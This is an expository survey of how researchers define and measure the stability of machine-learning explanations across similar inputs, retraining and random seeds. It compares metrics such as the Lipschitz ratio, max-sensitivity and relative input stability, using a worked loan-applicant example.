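# Stability of explanations in machine learning: across similar inputs, after retraining, and what "robust" means

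## What an explanation is and what can make it change

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. A bank might give a model an applicant's income, credit score and years in work, get back a number, and refuse the loan if the number is too low. The number comes without reasons, so the bank might also run an explanation method (or explainer), a procedure that takes the model and usually one input and returns an account of what the prediction depends on. After running one for an applicant it has refused, the bank might tell her that her low income was the main reason.

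The bank also refuses another applicant with almost the same income, credit score and work history, and tells him that the main reason was his credit score. Some months later, the bank retrains the model on newer data and runs the explainer again on the first applicant's unchanged file. The explainer now ranks her credit score first too. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) describe how, after such retraining, an applicant who acted on the old explanation and raised her income has a smaller chance of approval than she had reason to expect.

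A model may give similar explanations for similar inputs, and an input may keep its explanation when the model changes. Researchers call these properties "stability" or "robustness", but they do not agree on which word goes with which. When explanations differ, the explainer is not always at fault, since a new model may really give more weight to credit scores than the old one did. We need to know what changed before we can tell whether the explainer is at fault.

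### The four ingredients

Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, write an explanation as g(·; f, X), so that the model f and the data X can vary separately. With a symbol for the input and another for chance, this becomes

g(x; f, X, s)

where x is the input (the applicant's file), f is the trained model, X is the background data and s stands for the explainer's random draws. Background data matter because many explainers score a feature by comparing the applicant with other people. An income of $30,000 counts heavily against her if the incomes in X average $50,000, and hardly at all if they average $32,000. The draws matter because many explainers try out random variations of the input, so that two runs can differ with everything else equal.

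Each kind of stability test moves one ingredient and tries to hold the others still:

| Test | Input x | Model f | Background data X | Explainer's draws s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input stability | a similar input | same | same | same, or averaged out |
| Retraining stability | same | a model trained on new or changed data | same, to isolate the model's part | same, or averaged out |
| Seed stability | same | a model trained on the same data with another random seed | same | same, or averaged out |

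The random seed in the last row is the training seed, which controls random parts of training such as a neural network's starting weights. It is separate from s, and a new training seed is written as a new f. Seed stability can fail because many models predict about equally well but work differently, which researchers call model multiplicity or the Rashomon effect.

Retraining is the test in which it is hardest to isolate the cause of a changed explanation. A bank that retrains will usually use a new training seed, and it may refresh X along with the training data. When Meyer and colleagues retrained networks from scratch, they started both trainings from the same random weights, because earlier work had found that attributions change with the seed alone. Baniecki and colleagues separate three cases of data change: only X changes; new training data change f while the explainer keeps the old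 X; or both change together, as when a model learns from a stream of data. Someone looking for the cause of a change needs to separate these cases, but the applicant sees only the combined effect.

An explanation can also change with the explainer's settings, such as how many random variations it tries and what it substitutes for a removed feature. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, treat sensitivity to these settings as separate from sensitivity to the input or to the model. The settings have to be chosen, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method in the family they survey defines importance through such choices and that a result means little unless its author reports them. In the notation here, the settings are part of g, and a stability test holds g fixed.

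Using two different methods to explain the same prediction also changes g. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often run into methods that disagreed. Such disagreement is a nuisance, but it is a different problem from instability.

### How the common methods work

Most of the research concerns feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its part in a prediction. The simplest kind is the input gradient, ∇ₓf, which measures how fast the model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It requires a differentiable model, such as a neural network, and uses only x and f.

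Raw gradients tend to be noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) addresses this by adding random Gaussian noise to the input n times, taking the gradient at each noisy copy and averaging the n results. The explanation then also depends on s and on two settings, n and the size of the added noise.

LIME needs no access to the model's internals. The method, proposed by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switches off random parts of the input (words in a text, patches of an image), runs the model on each altered version, and weights each version by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. LIME then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to the weighted results, and those coefficients are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust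 to sampling noise because distant samples carry little weight. In the notation above, this claim covers changes in s but not in x or f.

SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It starts from the average prediction over the background data, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction shifts at each step. The shifts generally depend on the order, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders. The resulting scores add up to the difference between her prediction and the average. With 20 features there are over a million subsets to evaluate, so software approximates the scores. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists sampling feature combinations and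 weighted linear regression among the usual methods. SHAP in this form uses all four ingredients.

The role of X is easiest to see in a linear model with independent features, where Lundberg and Lee show that the SHAP score of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

with wᵢ the model's weight for the feature and E[xᵢ] its background average. Give income a weight of 0.02 per thousand dollars. An applicant on $30,000 scores −0.4 for income against a background average of $50,000, and −0.04 against an average of $32,000. The model and the applicant are the same in both calculations. With correlated features there is a further choice. The software can fill in an unrevealed feature with any value from X, or only with values that go together with the revealed ones, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two options agree only when the features are independent.

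A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input that would receive a different decision ("the bank would have approved you at an income of $41,000"). A program finds it by searching for a small change to x that flips the output of f.

Global effect curves describe a whole model rather than its prediction for one applicant. A partial dependence curve shows the model's average prediction when income is set to $30,000 in every row of X, and likewise for other incomes. Accumulated local effects correct for correlated features. This method sorts the rows into narrow income bands, averages within each band how much the prediction changes between the band's lower and upper edges, and adds up the averages from the lowest band onward. Input stability does not arise for these curves, as Subhash and colleagues point out for global explanations in general, but the other ingredients still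 matter. In an example from Baniecki and colleagues, the model returns 1 when two features have the same sign and 0 otherwise. The partial dependence on the first feature, at any positive value, is then the share of cases in X whose second feature is positive, so new background data can move the whole curve even when the model is fixed.

### Comparing two explanations

The simplest measure of how far apart two attributions are is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between their feature scores. It suits comparisons within one method but is nearly useless between methods, and 24 of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable. Even within one method, the distance depends on the overall scale of the scores as well as their relative sizes. If retraining doubles the model's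 gradient everywhere, the distance between the old and new gradients is large, although the features' relative scores have not changed.

Rank correlation ignores the scale of the scores. Spearman's version replaces the scores with ranks and computes 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where d is a feature's difference in rank and K is the number of features. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

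Top-k agreement is the number of features that two explanations share among their k highest-scoring features, divided by k. Krishna and colleagues pick those features by magnitude, so a score of −0.4 outranks one of 0.3. Their stricter "sign agreement" counts a shared feature only if it pushes the prediction in the same direction in both explanations. Meyer and colleagues use sign agreement and two all-or-nothing measures. Signed-set agreement is 1 if both top-k sets contain the same features with the same signs, and 0 otherwise. Consistent direction of contribution is 1 if every feature in either top-k set has the same sign in the other explanation, even if it isn't in that explanation's top-k set, and 0 otherwise.

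These measures can give opposite verdicts on the same pair. Meyer and colleagues illustrate top-2 features with the scores −0.1, −0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Attach loan features to them, count negative scores as pushing towards refusal, and suppose that retraining reverses the last one:

| | Account age | Income | Years in work | Credit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
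| After retraining | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Income and credit score are the top two both times, so top-2 agreement is 1. Sign agreement is 0.5, and both all-or-nothing measures are 0. Ranking the features by magnitude gives a rank correlation of 1, while ranking them by signed score, as Subhash and colleagues do, gives 0.4. The Euclidean distance is 0.6, more than the length of the first attribution (about 0.55). The applicant sees that her credit score used to help her and now hurts her. One data scientist in the interviews described nearly the same case, in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another, and called it a clear disagreement.

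Near-ties produce the opposite mistake. If the last two scores in the first row change from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.26 and 0.24, the distance is under 0.1, but top-2 agreement falls to a half. Top-k agreement also has a minimum above zero when there are few features. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five features out of seven. Any two sets of five out of seven share at least three members, so plain top-5 agreement cannot drop below 0.6, and a value of 0.7 is close to the minimum.

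### Lipschitz constant and faithfulness

For input stability the distance between explanations is only half of what one needs, since applicants who differ a great deal have no claim to the same explanation. The Lipschitz constant brings in the other half. It is the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives the formal condition: a function h is L-Lipschitz if

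‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. Here h is the explainer with f, X and s fixed. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, with their features rescaled to comparable units, and their explanations are 0.6 apart, then L is at least 6.

Comparing every pair of inputs is more than most people want. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, see no reason to expect uniform explanations for very distant inputs, so they take the largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input within a small neighbourhood of each input. They say that no single value of this ratio is ideal, and they use it only to compare methods.

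The model also has a Lipschitz constant, which is easy to confuse with the explainer's. For example, the one-feature model f(x) = sin(100x)/100 has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its output stays between −0.01 and 0.01. But its gradient, cos(100x), swings from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.03 and has a Lipschitz constant of 100. Two nearly identical inputs can therefore get nearly identical predictions but opposite gradient explanations. This is due to the model's curvature, meaning how fast its gradient changes as the input moves.

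The gradient in this example is correct at both points. The degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes is called its faithfulness. Stability is easy to achieve without faithfulness. An explainer that outputs "income" for every applicant has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and gives the same explanation after any retraining, but it carries no information about f. Subhash and colleagues describe two broad ways to measure faithfulness. If the explanation can make predictions, as LIME's linear model can, one compares them with those of the model being explained. If it is only a list of scores, one alters the features it marks as important and checks that the output changes, or alters the ones it marks as unimportant and checks that the output stays the same.

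Either way, someone has to choose how large a region the explanation covers. Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local faithfulness, meaning that the explanation should match the model's behaviour near the input, and σ sets the size of that region. In the sine example, the gradient is faithful over distances of about a thousandth. A straight line fitted over a neighbourhood of width 1 would be almost flat, stay within about 0.01 of the model throughout, and barely change from one input to the next.

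## How the literature defines stability, robustness and consistency

In everyday speech "robust" describes one thing at a time: a coffee machine is robust if it generally works. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, find this too vague for machine learning, because it leaves open what the thing is supposed to withstand. They define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which someone varies to test it. The definition also needs a domain, meaning the range of changes to the modifier that count, and a tolerance, meaning the amount by which the target may move. A target T is robust to a modifier M if

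d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

where D is the domain, α is the tolerance, d is a measure of distance, and do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to the value m.

In the linear loan model from the previous section, these choices determine whether an explanation counts as robust. An extra $1,000 of income moves an applicant's SHAP score for income by 0.02. Suppose that score is the target and the tolerance is 0.1. If the modifier is her income, the score is robust over a domain of incomes within $5,000 of hers, but not over one that extends to $10,000. If the modifier is the background data, the score isn't robust to a fall in average income from $50,000 to $32,000, which moves it by 0.36. All three verdicts are correct, so a claim that her explanation is robust is of little use to her unless it specifies the target, modifier, domain and tolerance.

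Freiesleben and Grote think no single domain or tolerance suits every case. They would allow much less tolerance for a tool that helps doctors make decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They also point out that a target is robust only in a trivial sense when the modifier has no effect on it, as with the explainer that outputs "income" for every applicant.

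Most robustness research in machine learning has a different target, the model's performance once people use it. A hospital's new X-ray scanner may lower the accuracy of a model trained on images from the old one (a natural distribution shift), or an attacker may add noise that humans don't notice but that makes the model fail (an adversarial attack). Freiesleben and Grote require the modifier to come before the target in the process of building and using a model. Explanations come late in that process, so nearly everything can be a modifier, from the training data to the explainer's settings. With so many possible modifiers, it is not surprising that researchers use many definitions.

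In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) object to the "do" in the formula. They find it strange to say that changing an assumption "causes" a result to change when the result simply follows from the assumptions. Freiesleben and Grote admit that causal language isn't needed for a purely functional relationship, but defend using it because models run on physical machines. The objection makes little difference for input stability, since the two explanations are two values of one function. The causal reading is more useful for retraining, where new training data change the explanation by changing the model.

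### Fixed and changing models

Baniecki and colleagues report two meanings of "stability" in the literature: similar explanations for similar instances, and similar explanations after retraining the model on new data. They treat both as forms of robustness. Meyer and colleagues note in a footnote that the literature uses these terms inconsistently, so they reserve "robustness" for a fixed model and "stability" for a changing one.

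Others use "stability" the opposite way. *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations* (Gawantka, Just and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2019 definition by Carvalho and colleagues, in which stability compares a fixed model's explanations of similar instances and "consistency" compares explanations from different models. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) traces this vocabulary to a 2018 framework by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec. A software vendor could therefore advertise "high explanation stability" after testing a single fixed model. A bank that had learned the term from Meyer and colleagues would take this to mean that its explanations will stay similar after the model is retrained.

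Meyer and colleagues' usage has a precedent in learning theory, where "algorithmic stability" means that a training procedure's outputs stay consistent when it runs on different but similarly distributed data. They note that other researchers have applied the idea to explanations by requiring attributions to stay consistent when the dataset is resampled. Meyer and colleagues drop the assumption that the new data resemble the old, so their definition suits a bank whose applicants change over the years.

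The terms "input stability" and "retraining stability" avoid the clash because each contains the name of its modifier.

### The meanings of "consistency"

"Consistency" also has several meanings. In the oldest definition that Dembinsky and colleagues found, from 1995, an explanation method is consistent if repeating it produces equivalent results. Only the explainer's random draws vary between these runs. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec instead mean that different models trained on the same data yield similar explanations, which includes seed stability. Schuster and Boge apply the term to results from different explanation methods.

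Dembinsky and colleagues adopt the 1995 meaning and reject the one about different models. They argue that two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning, so their explanations need not match. This is a good reason not to treat a difference between models as a fault in the explainer, but the difference may still be worth measuring. For example, an applicant might want to know that the main reason she was refused would have been different if training had started from other random weights.

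For repeated runs on one input and one model, Gawantka and colleagues prefer the word "reliability", having called the same property "reproducibility/stability" in earlier work. They run the explainer c times, compute each feature's mean score μ and standard deviation σ, and form the confidence interval

μ ± 1.96σ/√c

More runs shrink the interval for any explainer whose scores have a finite spread, even though a narrow interval is supposed to indicate a reliable explainer. If σ is 0.1, 100 runs give an interval of about ±0.02 around the mean, but the score from any single run can easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2. The bank's applicant probably gets the result of a single run, so σ is more useful to her than the interval.

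### Conditions on the prediction

A small change to an input sometimes flips the decision. Suppose the bank approves everyone with an income above $41,000. An applicant on $41,100 is approved and one on $40,900 is refused, so their explanations might well differ. This raises the question of whether the difference counts against the explainer.

Carvalho and colleagues say that slight variations in the input should not change the explanation much unless they also strongly change the prediction. Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, report that all the input tests they cover compare only inputs with the same or quite similar predictions. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make no exception for changes in the prediction. They use the largest ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input. Subhash and colleagues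 warn that forcing this ratio below a threshold makes explanations insensitive to every small change, including those that alter the prediction. Schuster and Boge compare pairs of an input and its output, so two applicants with nearly equal incomes can still count as far apart if only one gets the loan.

Subhash and colleagues describe a fairness measure by Dai and colleagues under which the explanation should change about as much as the model's output when only a protected attribute, such as gender, changes. An explanation that stays the same while the output changes would hide the model's use of gender, and the measure counts this as a failure.

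For tests that change the model, the usual condition is looser. Mishra and colleagues require only that the new model have similar predictive performance. Two models that are each right about 90% of applicants can disagree about as many as 20% of them if they are wrong about different people. A test that meets the condition may therefore compare the old model's explanation for refusing an applicant with the new model's explanation for approving the same applicant.

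Gawantka and colleagues propose another condition, that a stable explanation should change little when *unimportant* features vary slightly. They give the example of a job applicant with 14 rather than 16 years in a job. This condition is hard to apply because the tester would have to know before running the test which features are unimportant, which is what the explainer is meant to identify.

### Definitions that require a difference

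Every definition so far limits how much the explanation may change. Some definitions also require a minimum amount of change. Gawantka and colleagues take two properties, identity and separability, from a taxonomy by Löfström and colleagues (2022). Identity means that identical instances should have identical explanations, and separability means that non-identical instances should have different ones.

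The literal definition of separability is too strict. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every applicant, because an extra thousand dollars of income always has the same effect. A gradient explainer that reports this is perfectly faithful and has perfect input stability, but it violates separability for every pair of applicants. SHAP satisfies separability on the same model because its scores depend on how far each applicant is from the average. The gradient violates it only because it measures something different, the effect of changing an input.

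Schuster and Boge define explanation method robustness as two requirements. A method must give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct cases, where a case is either a model or an input with its output. Because distinct cases sometimes deserve the same explanation, they also offer a weaker version of the second requirement, which requires that nearly identical explanations be improbable among pairs that differ by more than a set amount. The linear gradient fails the weaker version too, since its explanations are identical with probability 1. Schuster and Boge would let a tester exempt regions where explanations ought to agree, but for the linear gradient the exemption would have to cover all applicants.

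The target-and-modifier account limits how much an explanation may change but doesn't set a minimum. If an explanation stays the same when its model changes, Freiesleben and Grote can only call it robust and then add that this kind of robustness is bad. Schuster and Boge's definition counts it as a failure of robustness, which seems closer to what people want the word to mean.

### Other modifiers and other targets

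Schuster and Boge also define "explanatory robustness", in which the modifier is the explanation method. Different methods with the same goal should give the same explanation for the same case and different explanations for different cases. Because LIME coefficients and SHAP scores are on different scales, the definition includes a function that makes one method's output comparable with another's. They think this function is hard to define but can usually be found. Since the methods must share a goal, the definition excludes some comparisons, such as a SHAP summary of a whole model with a LIME explanation of one prediction. They want each method to pass the test of explanation method robustness first, because several methods may agree on a wrong explanation.

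In some definitions, the target is the model's prediction rather than the explanation. Subhash and colleagues describe the "hyperbox" explanations of Dandl and colleagues (2023), which give a range of values for each feature around the input. The model's prediction should stay about the same within this box, so the explanation itself defines the domain. The bank might tell an applicant that it would refuse anyone with an income between $25,000 and $38,000 and an account less than three years old. Dandl and colleagues measure the box's precision as the share of data points inside it whose predictions are close enough to the original one. A box can have perfect precision even if the explainer would draw a very different box for a nearly identical applicant, so this kind of stability does not imply input stability.

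### Worst case and average

Suppose we compare the explanation for one applicant with the explanations for 1,000 very similar people. It differs by 0.01 for 999 of them and by 0.6 for the last one. With a tolerance of 0.1, the explainer fails if we use the largest difference but passes if we use the average, which is just under 0.011.

Freiesleben and Grote define robustness by the worst case, so every value in the domain counts equally and a single outlier is enough to break it. They treat weighting the possibilities by likelihood as part of uncertainty quantification, which they regard as a complement to robustness. Subhash and colleagues use "robustness" for both kinds of measure, and note that a maximum may reflect a few isolated points rather than the explainer's general behaviour.

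The choice should depend on who picks the inputs. An attacker will look for the one bad case in a thousand, while an ordinary applicant is unlikely to run into it. The worst case is also hard to measure. Gawantka and colleagues estimate maxima by sampling nearby inputs, which can only underestimate them. In this example, 100 random draws would miss the bad case about nine times in ten.

Baniecki and colleagues prove a mathematical bound on how far a partial dependence curve can move when the background data changes. The bound covers every case without sampling. If the model's output never exceeds B in absolute value, no point on the curve can move by more than 2B times the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For outputs between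 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.1, the curve moves by at most 0.2. The bound doesn't set a tolerance, so the bank still has to decide whether 0.2 is too much.

The table compares the definitions. "Left open" means that the definition is stated in words and could refer to either an average or a worst case.

| Author | Word used | What varies | What is fixed | What must stay the same | Average or worst case |
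|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | robustness | input | model | explanation | left open |
| Meyer and colleagues | stability | training data, and so the model | input | explanation | average |
| Baniecki and colleagues | robustness | background data or model | the point on the curve | global explanation | worst case |
| Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec; Carvalho and colleagues | stability | input, slightly | model, and roughly the prediction | explanation | left open |
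| Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec; Carvalho and colleagues | consistency | model | input | explanation | left open |
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | robustness | input, within a neighbourhood | model | explanation, relative to the change in input | worst case |
| Mishra and colleagues | robustness | input, model or explainer's settings | prediction, or predictive performance | explanation | left open |
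| Dembinsky and colleagues | continuity | input or model, slightly | ideally the model's behaviour | explanation | left open |
| Dembinsky and colleagues | consistency | explainer's draws | input and model | explanation | every run |
| Gawantka and colleagues | reliability | explainer's draws | input and model | explanation | average |
| Löfström and colleagues | separability | input | model | nothing: explanations must differ | every pair |
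| Schuster and Boge | explanatory robustness | explanation method | case and goal | explanation, after translation (and it must differ between distinct cases) | worst case |
| Schuster and Boge | explanation method robustness | input with its output, or model | explanation method | explanation, for similar cases (and it must differ for distinct ones) | worst case; the weaker floor uses a probability |
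| Dandl and colleagues | precision | input, within a box | model | prediction | average |

### How the surveys sort the terms

In a 2021 workshop paper, Mishra and colleagues use "robustness" as an umbrella term and divide the research into robustness to input perturbations, to model changes and to the explainer's settings. They found that one group used "sensitivity" for changes to inputs or models, another used "robustness" for a similar idea, and some researchers used "stability" for sensitivity to settings.

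Mishra and colleagues' scheme is close to the target-and-modifier account, but one case does not fit their own conditions. Under model changes, they include an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues (2018), who replaced a trained network with a randomly initialised one and checked whether the explanations changed. Mishra and colleagues require the models compared in this category to have similar predictive performance, which a trained network and a random one do not. A good explanation should also change in this test, whereas it should stay the same in the category's other tests.

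Subhash and colleagues also gather many formulas under "robustness", and they split input changes into general, adversarial and group changes. They say that an explanation should change a lot when the model's weights are randomized. Their measures for changed models cover random weights, adversarial manipulation and shuffled training labels, but they don't list ordinary retraining on new data separately, though it is the change a bank's applicant is most likely to encounter. Their remark that robustness does not apply to global explanations holds only for changes to the input. Their category of model changes applies to a partial dependence curve, which is a global explanation, and Baniecki and colleagues devote a paper to the robustness of such curves.

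Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups under seven headings. They use "continuity" instead of "stability" or "robustness" to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model. In their usage, continuity covers similar inputs, similar models and deliberate attacks, while consistency covers repeated runs. Yet they describe three earlier papers as listing "stability" as a desired property in one passage, and as using "robustness" for the same property a few pages later.

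Seed stability has no clear place in this arrangement. Dembinsky and colleagues want similar models to have similar explanations, but they do not expect this of different models. Two networks trained from different seeds may agree on nearly every prediction and still have quite different weights. Continuity requires their explanations to match if similarity means similar predictions, but not if it means similar internal workings. Schuster and Boge face the same choice when they define the distance between two models. They suggest that comparing output distributions is usually enough, but that architectural details may sometimes matter too.

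The surveys also disagree about how to classify the explainer's random draws and reference data. Mishra and colleagues count the random seed as a setting, while Dembinsky and colleagues would treat it as a matter of consistency. Mishra and colleagues also count the baseline, the reference input that some methods compare with, as a setting, as do Subhash and colleagues. But Baniecki and colleagues treat background data, which play a similar role in partial dependence, as data that can shift. The classification affects who has to deal with the problem. A bank can fix a setting once and report it, but its customers' incomes will keep changing.

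### One explainer with opposite verdicts

A saliency map is a feature attribution that gives each pixel in an image a score. One simple kind multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness. For example, a linear model with weights 2, −2, 1 and −1 outputs 0.2 for an image whose four pixels have brightness 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.2. Brightening every pixel by 0.5 doesn't change the output, because the weights add up to zero. The last row below keeps the original image but replaces the weights with arbitrary numbers (−0.3, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.5) to imitate an untrained model.

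| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image and model | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Brighter image, same model | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Original image, random weights | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

Brightening the image changes both of the top two pixels, so top-2 agreement is 0, even though the prediction stays the same. Replacing the model changes neither, so top-2 agreement is 1. This explainer is therefore perfectly robust when the modifier is the model and not at all robust when the modifier is the image's brightness. The results for the plain gradient are roughly the opposite. Brightening doesn't affect it, but the random weights change one of its top two pixels.

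Real networks show the same pattern. Schuster and Boge describe an experiment in which a constant shift in the input changed several kinds of saliency map but left the predictions identical. They also describe Adebayo and colleagues' finding that many maps looked strikingly similar for trained and untrained networks. Subhash and colleagues report that one suspected cause is multiplying the gradient by the input, because the input can dominate the product. The example reproduces this effect. Not every saliency method has the problem. When Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, the maps from SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM (another gradient-based method) changed strongly.

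Even the failure under brightening depends on the domain. Schuster and Boge count the constant shift as a failure because they assume that the distance between inputs ignores overall changes in colour, but Euclidean distance does not. In the example, the brightened image is 1.0 away from the original, while a completely black image is 0.45 away. A tester who checked only images within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 would include the black image and miss the brightened one, on which the explanation fails.

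## Stability across similar inputs

A test of input stability scores how much explanations differ between similar inputs. An online catalogue of metrics by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists 19 papers on this kind of test, which differ mainly in which inputs they count as similar. The best-known formulas date from 2018 to 2022, and researchers designed the later ones to fix faults in the earlier ones.

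### The Lipschitz ratio and max-sensitivity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, estimate a local Lipschitz ratio, which compares an input only with its neighbours. If e(x) is the explanation of x, the ratio is

L̂(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over every x′ within a distance ε of x

The tester has to find the x′ that gives the maximum. If the explainer is differentiable, a program can follow the slope towards it. LIME and SHAP aren't, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next input to try. Each try requires running the explainer again, so they allowed only 40 tries for LIME, which was slow, and 200 for the other existing methods. A shorter search is more likely to miss the worst neighbour, so LIME's scores may be too low compared with the rest.

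The neighbourhood also contains inputs that could not exist, such as a defendant with 1.4 previous convictions. For discrete data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offer a second version that takes the maximum only over members of the dataset within ε of x. This version is quick to calculate and compares only real cases, but it is a weaker test because the dataset may not contain the worst neighbour. An applicant with an unusual file may have no neighbours in the dataset, in which case no score can be calculated for her.

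Both versions divide by the distance between the inputs, which is a problem for ordinary neural networks. Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. For two inputs 0.001 on either side of zero, the gradient changes by 1 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of 500. For two inputs 0.00001 on either side, the ratio is 50,000. The true maximum is infinite, so the number a tester reports depends on how close the search came to the jump.

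Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, avoid this by leaving out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r:

SENS(x, r) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖, over every x′ within a distance r of x

In the ReLU example, max-sensitivity is 1 for any radius that reaches across the jump. It is finite whenever the explanation's scores are bounded, so random sampling estimates it more steadily than it estimates the Lipschitz ratio. If the ratio within radius r is at most L, max-sensitivity is at most L × r. But the ratio can be infinite even when max-sensitivity is finite.

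Max-sensitivity does not divide the change in the explanation by the distance between the inputs, so a change at a neighbour 0.001 away counts the same as an equal change at the edge of the neighbourhood. Results are therefore comparable only at the same radius. They also depend on the scale of the explanations. If one method's scores are ten times as large as another's, its max-sensitivity is also ten times as large.

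### Relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* that the Lipschitz ratio is also flawed because it relies on the model treating similar inputs similarly. They trained a small network to separate two rings of points, then moved some test points slightly. Every moved point kept its predicted class, but some produced internal activations resembling those of the other class. An explanation that reflects how the model works should differ when the activations do, but the Lipschitz ratio counts that difference as instability.

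Agarwal and colleagues propose three replacements. All of them use the percentage change in each feature's score, so that methods with large and small scores become comparable. The first is relative input stability:

RIS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε_min)

The divisions by e(x) and x are feature by feature, and ε_min is a small number that keeps the denominator from reaching zero. The outer maximum runs over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Relative representation stability (RRS) puts the activations a(x) of a hidden layer in place of the input:

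RRS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖(a(x) − a(x′)) / a(x)‖, ε_min)

Relative output stability (ROS) is for people who cannot see inside the model. It uses only the logit u(x), the model's raw score before conversion to a probability:

ROS(x) = max ‖(e(x) − e(x′)) / e(x)‖ / max(‖u(x) − u(x′)‖, ε_min)

Despite the names, a higher value means a less stable explanation. A change in the explanation gives a high RRS if the model's activations stay the same, and a high ROS if its output stays the same. If the activations or output change too, the corresponding value can stay low.

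Agarwal and colleagues also bound RIS by the product of RRS, the hidden layer's Lipschitz constant, and ‖a(x)‖/‖x‖. Their derivation treats the norm of a vector of percentage changes as a ratio of two norms. The two quantities can differ a lot when one activation is much smaller than the others, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold, though it did in all their experiments.

### One pair of applicants

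Suppose an applicant has had her account for 1 year and has worked for 2 years, so x = (1, 2). A second applicant is identical except that he has had his account for 1.1 years, so x′ = (1.1, 2). The explainer gives the two features scores of (0.6, 0.4) for her and (0.3, 0.7) for him, so the higher-scoring feature changes from account age to years worked.

The scores differ by 0.3 and −0.3, a Euclidean distance of √0.18 ≈ 0.42. If no other neighbour gives a larger value, max-sensitivity at a radius of 0.1 is 0.42, and the Lipschitz ratio is 0.42/0.1 ≈ 4.2. Relative input stability (RIS) uses percentage changes instead. The first score falls by 50% and the second rises by 75%, which gives √(0.5² + 0.75²) ≈ 0.90. Only account age changes in the input, by 10%, so RIS is 0.90/0.1 ≈ 9.0.

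Now suppose the bank records account age in months. The applicants become (12, 2) and (13.2, 2). SHAP scores stay the same, because the model's weight per month is a twelfth of its weight per year. But a gradient measures the effect of one unit, so its score for account age becomes a twelfth of what it was.

| | Years | Months, SHAP-like scores | Months, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between inputs | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
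| Distance between explanations | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Lipschitz ratio | 4.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Relative input stability | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Switching from years to months lowers the Lipschitz ratio by more than a factor of ten, although nothing about the applicants or the model has changed. A fixed target for the ratio therefore makes little sense, though Agarwal and colleagues mention the view that it should ideally be close to 1.

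A tester can remove the units by standardising each feature, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. This makes the Lipschitz ratio usable. The division doesn't affect the relative measure, RIS, but the subtraction does, because it moves the zero point from which percentage changes are calculated. If account ages average 0.96 years with a standard deviation of 2, the two applicants' account ages become 0.02 and 0.07, a change of 250%, and RIS falls from 9.0 to 0.36.

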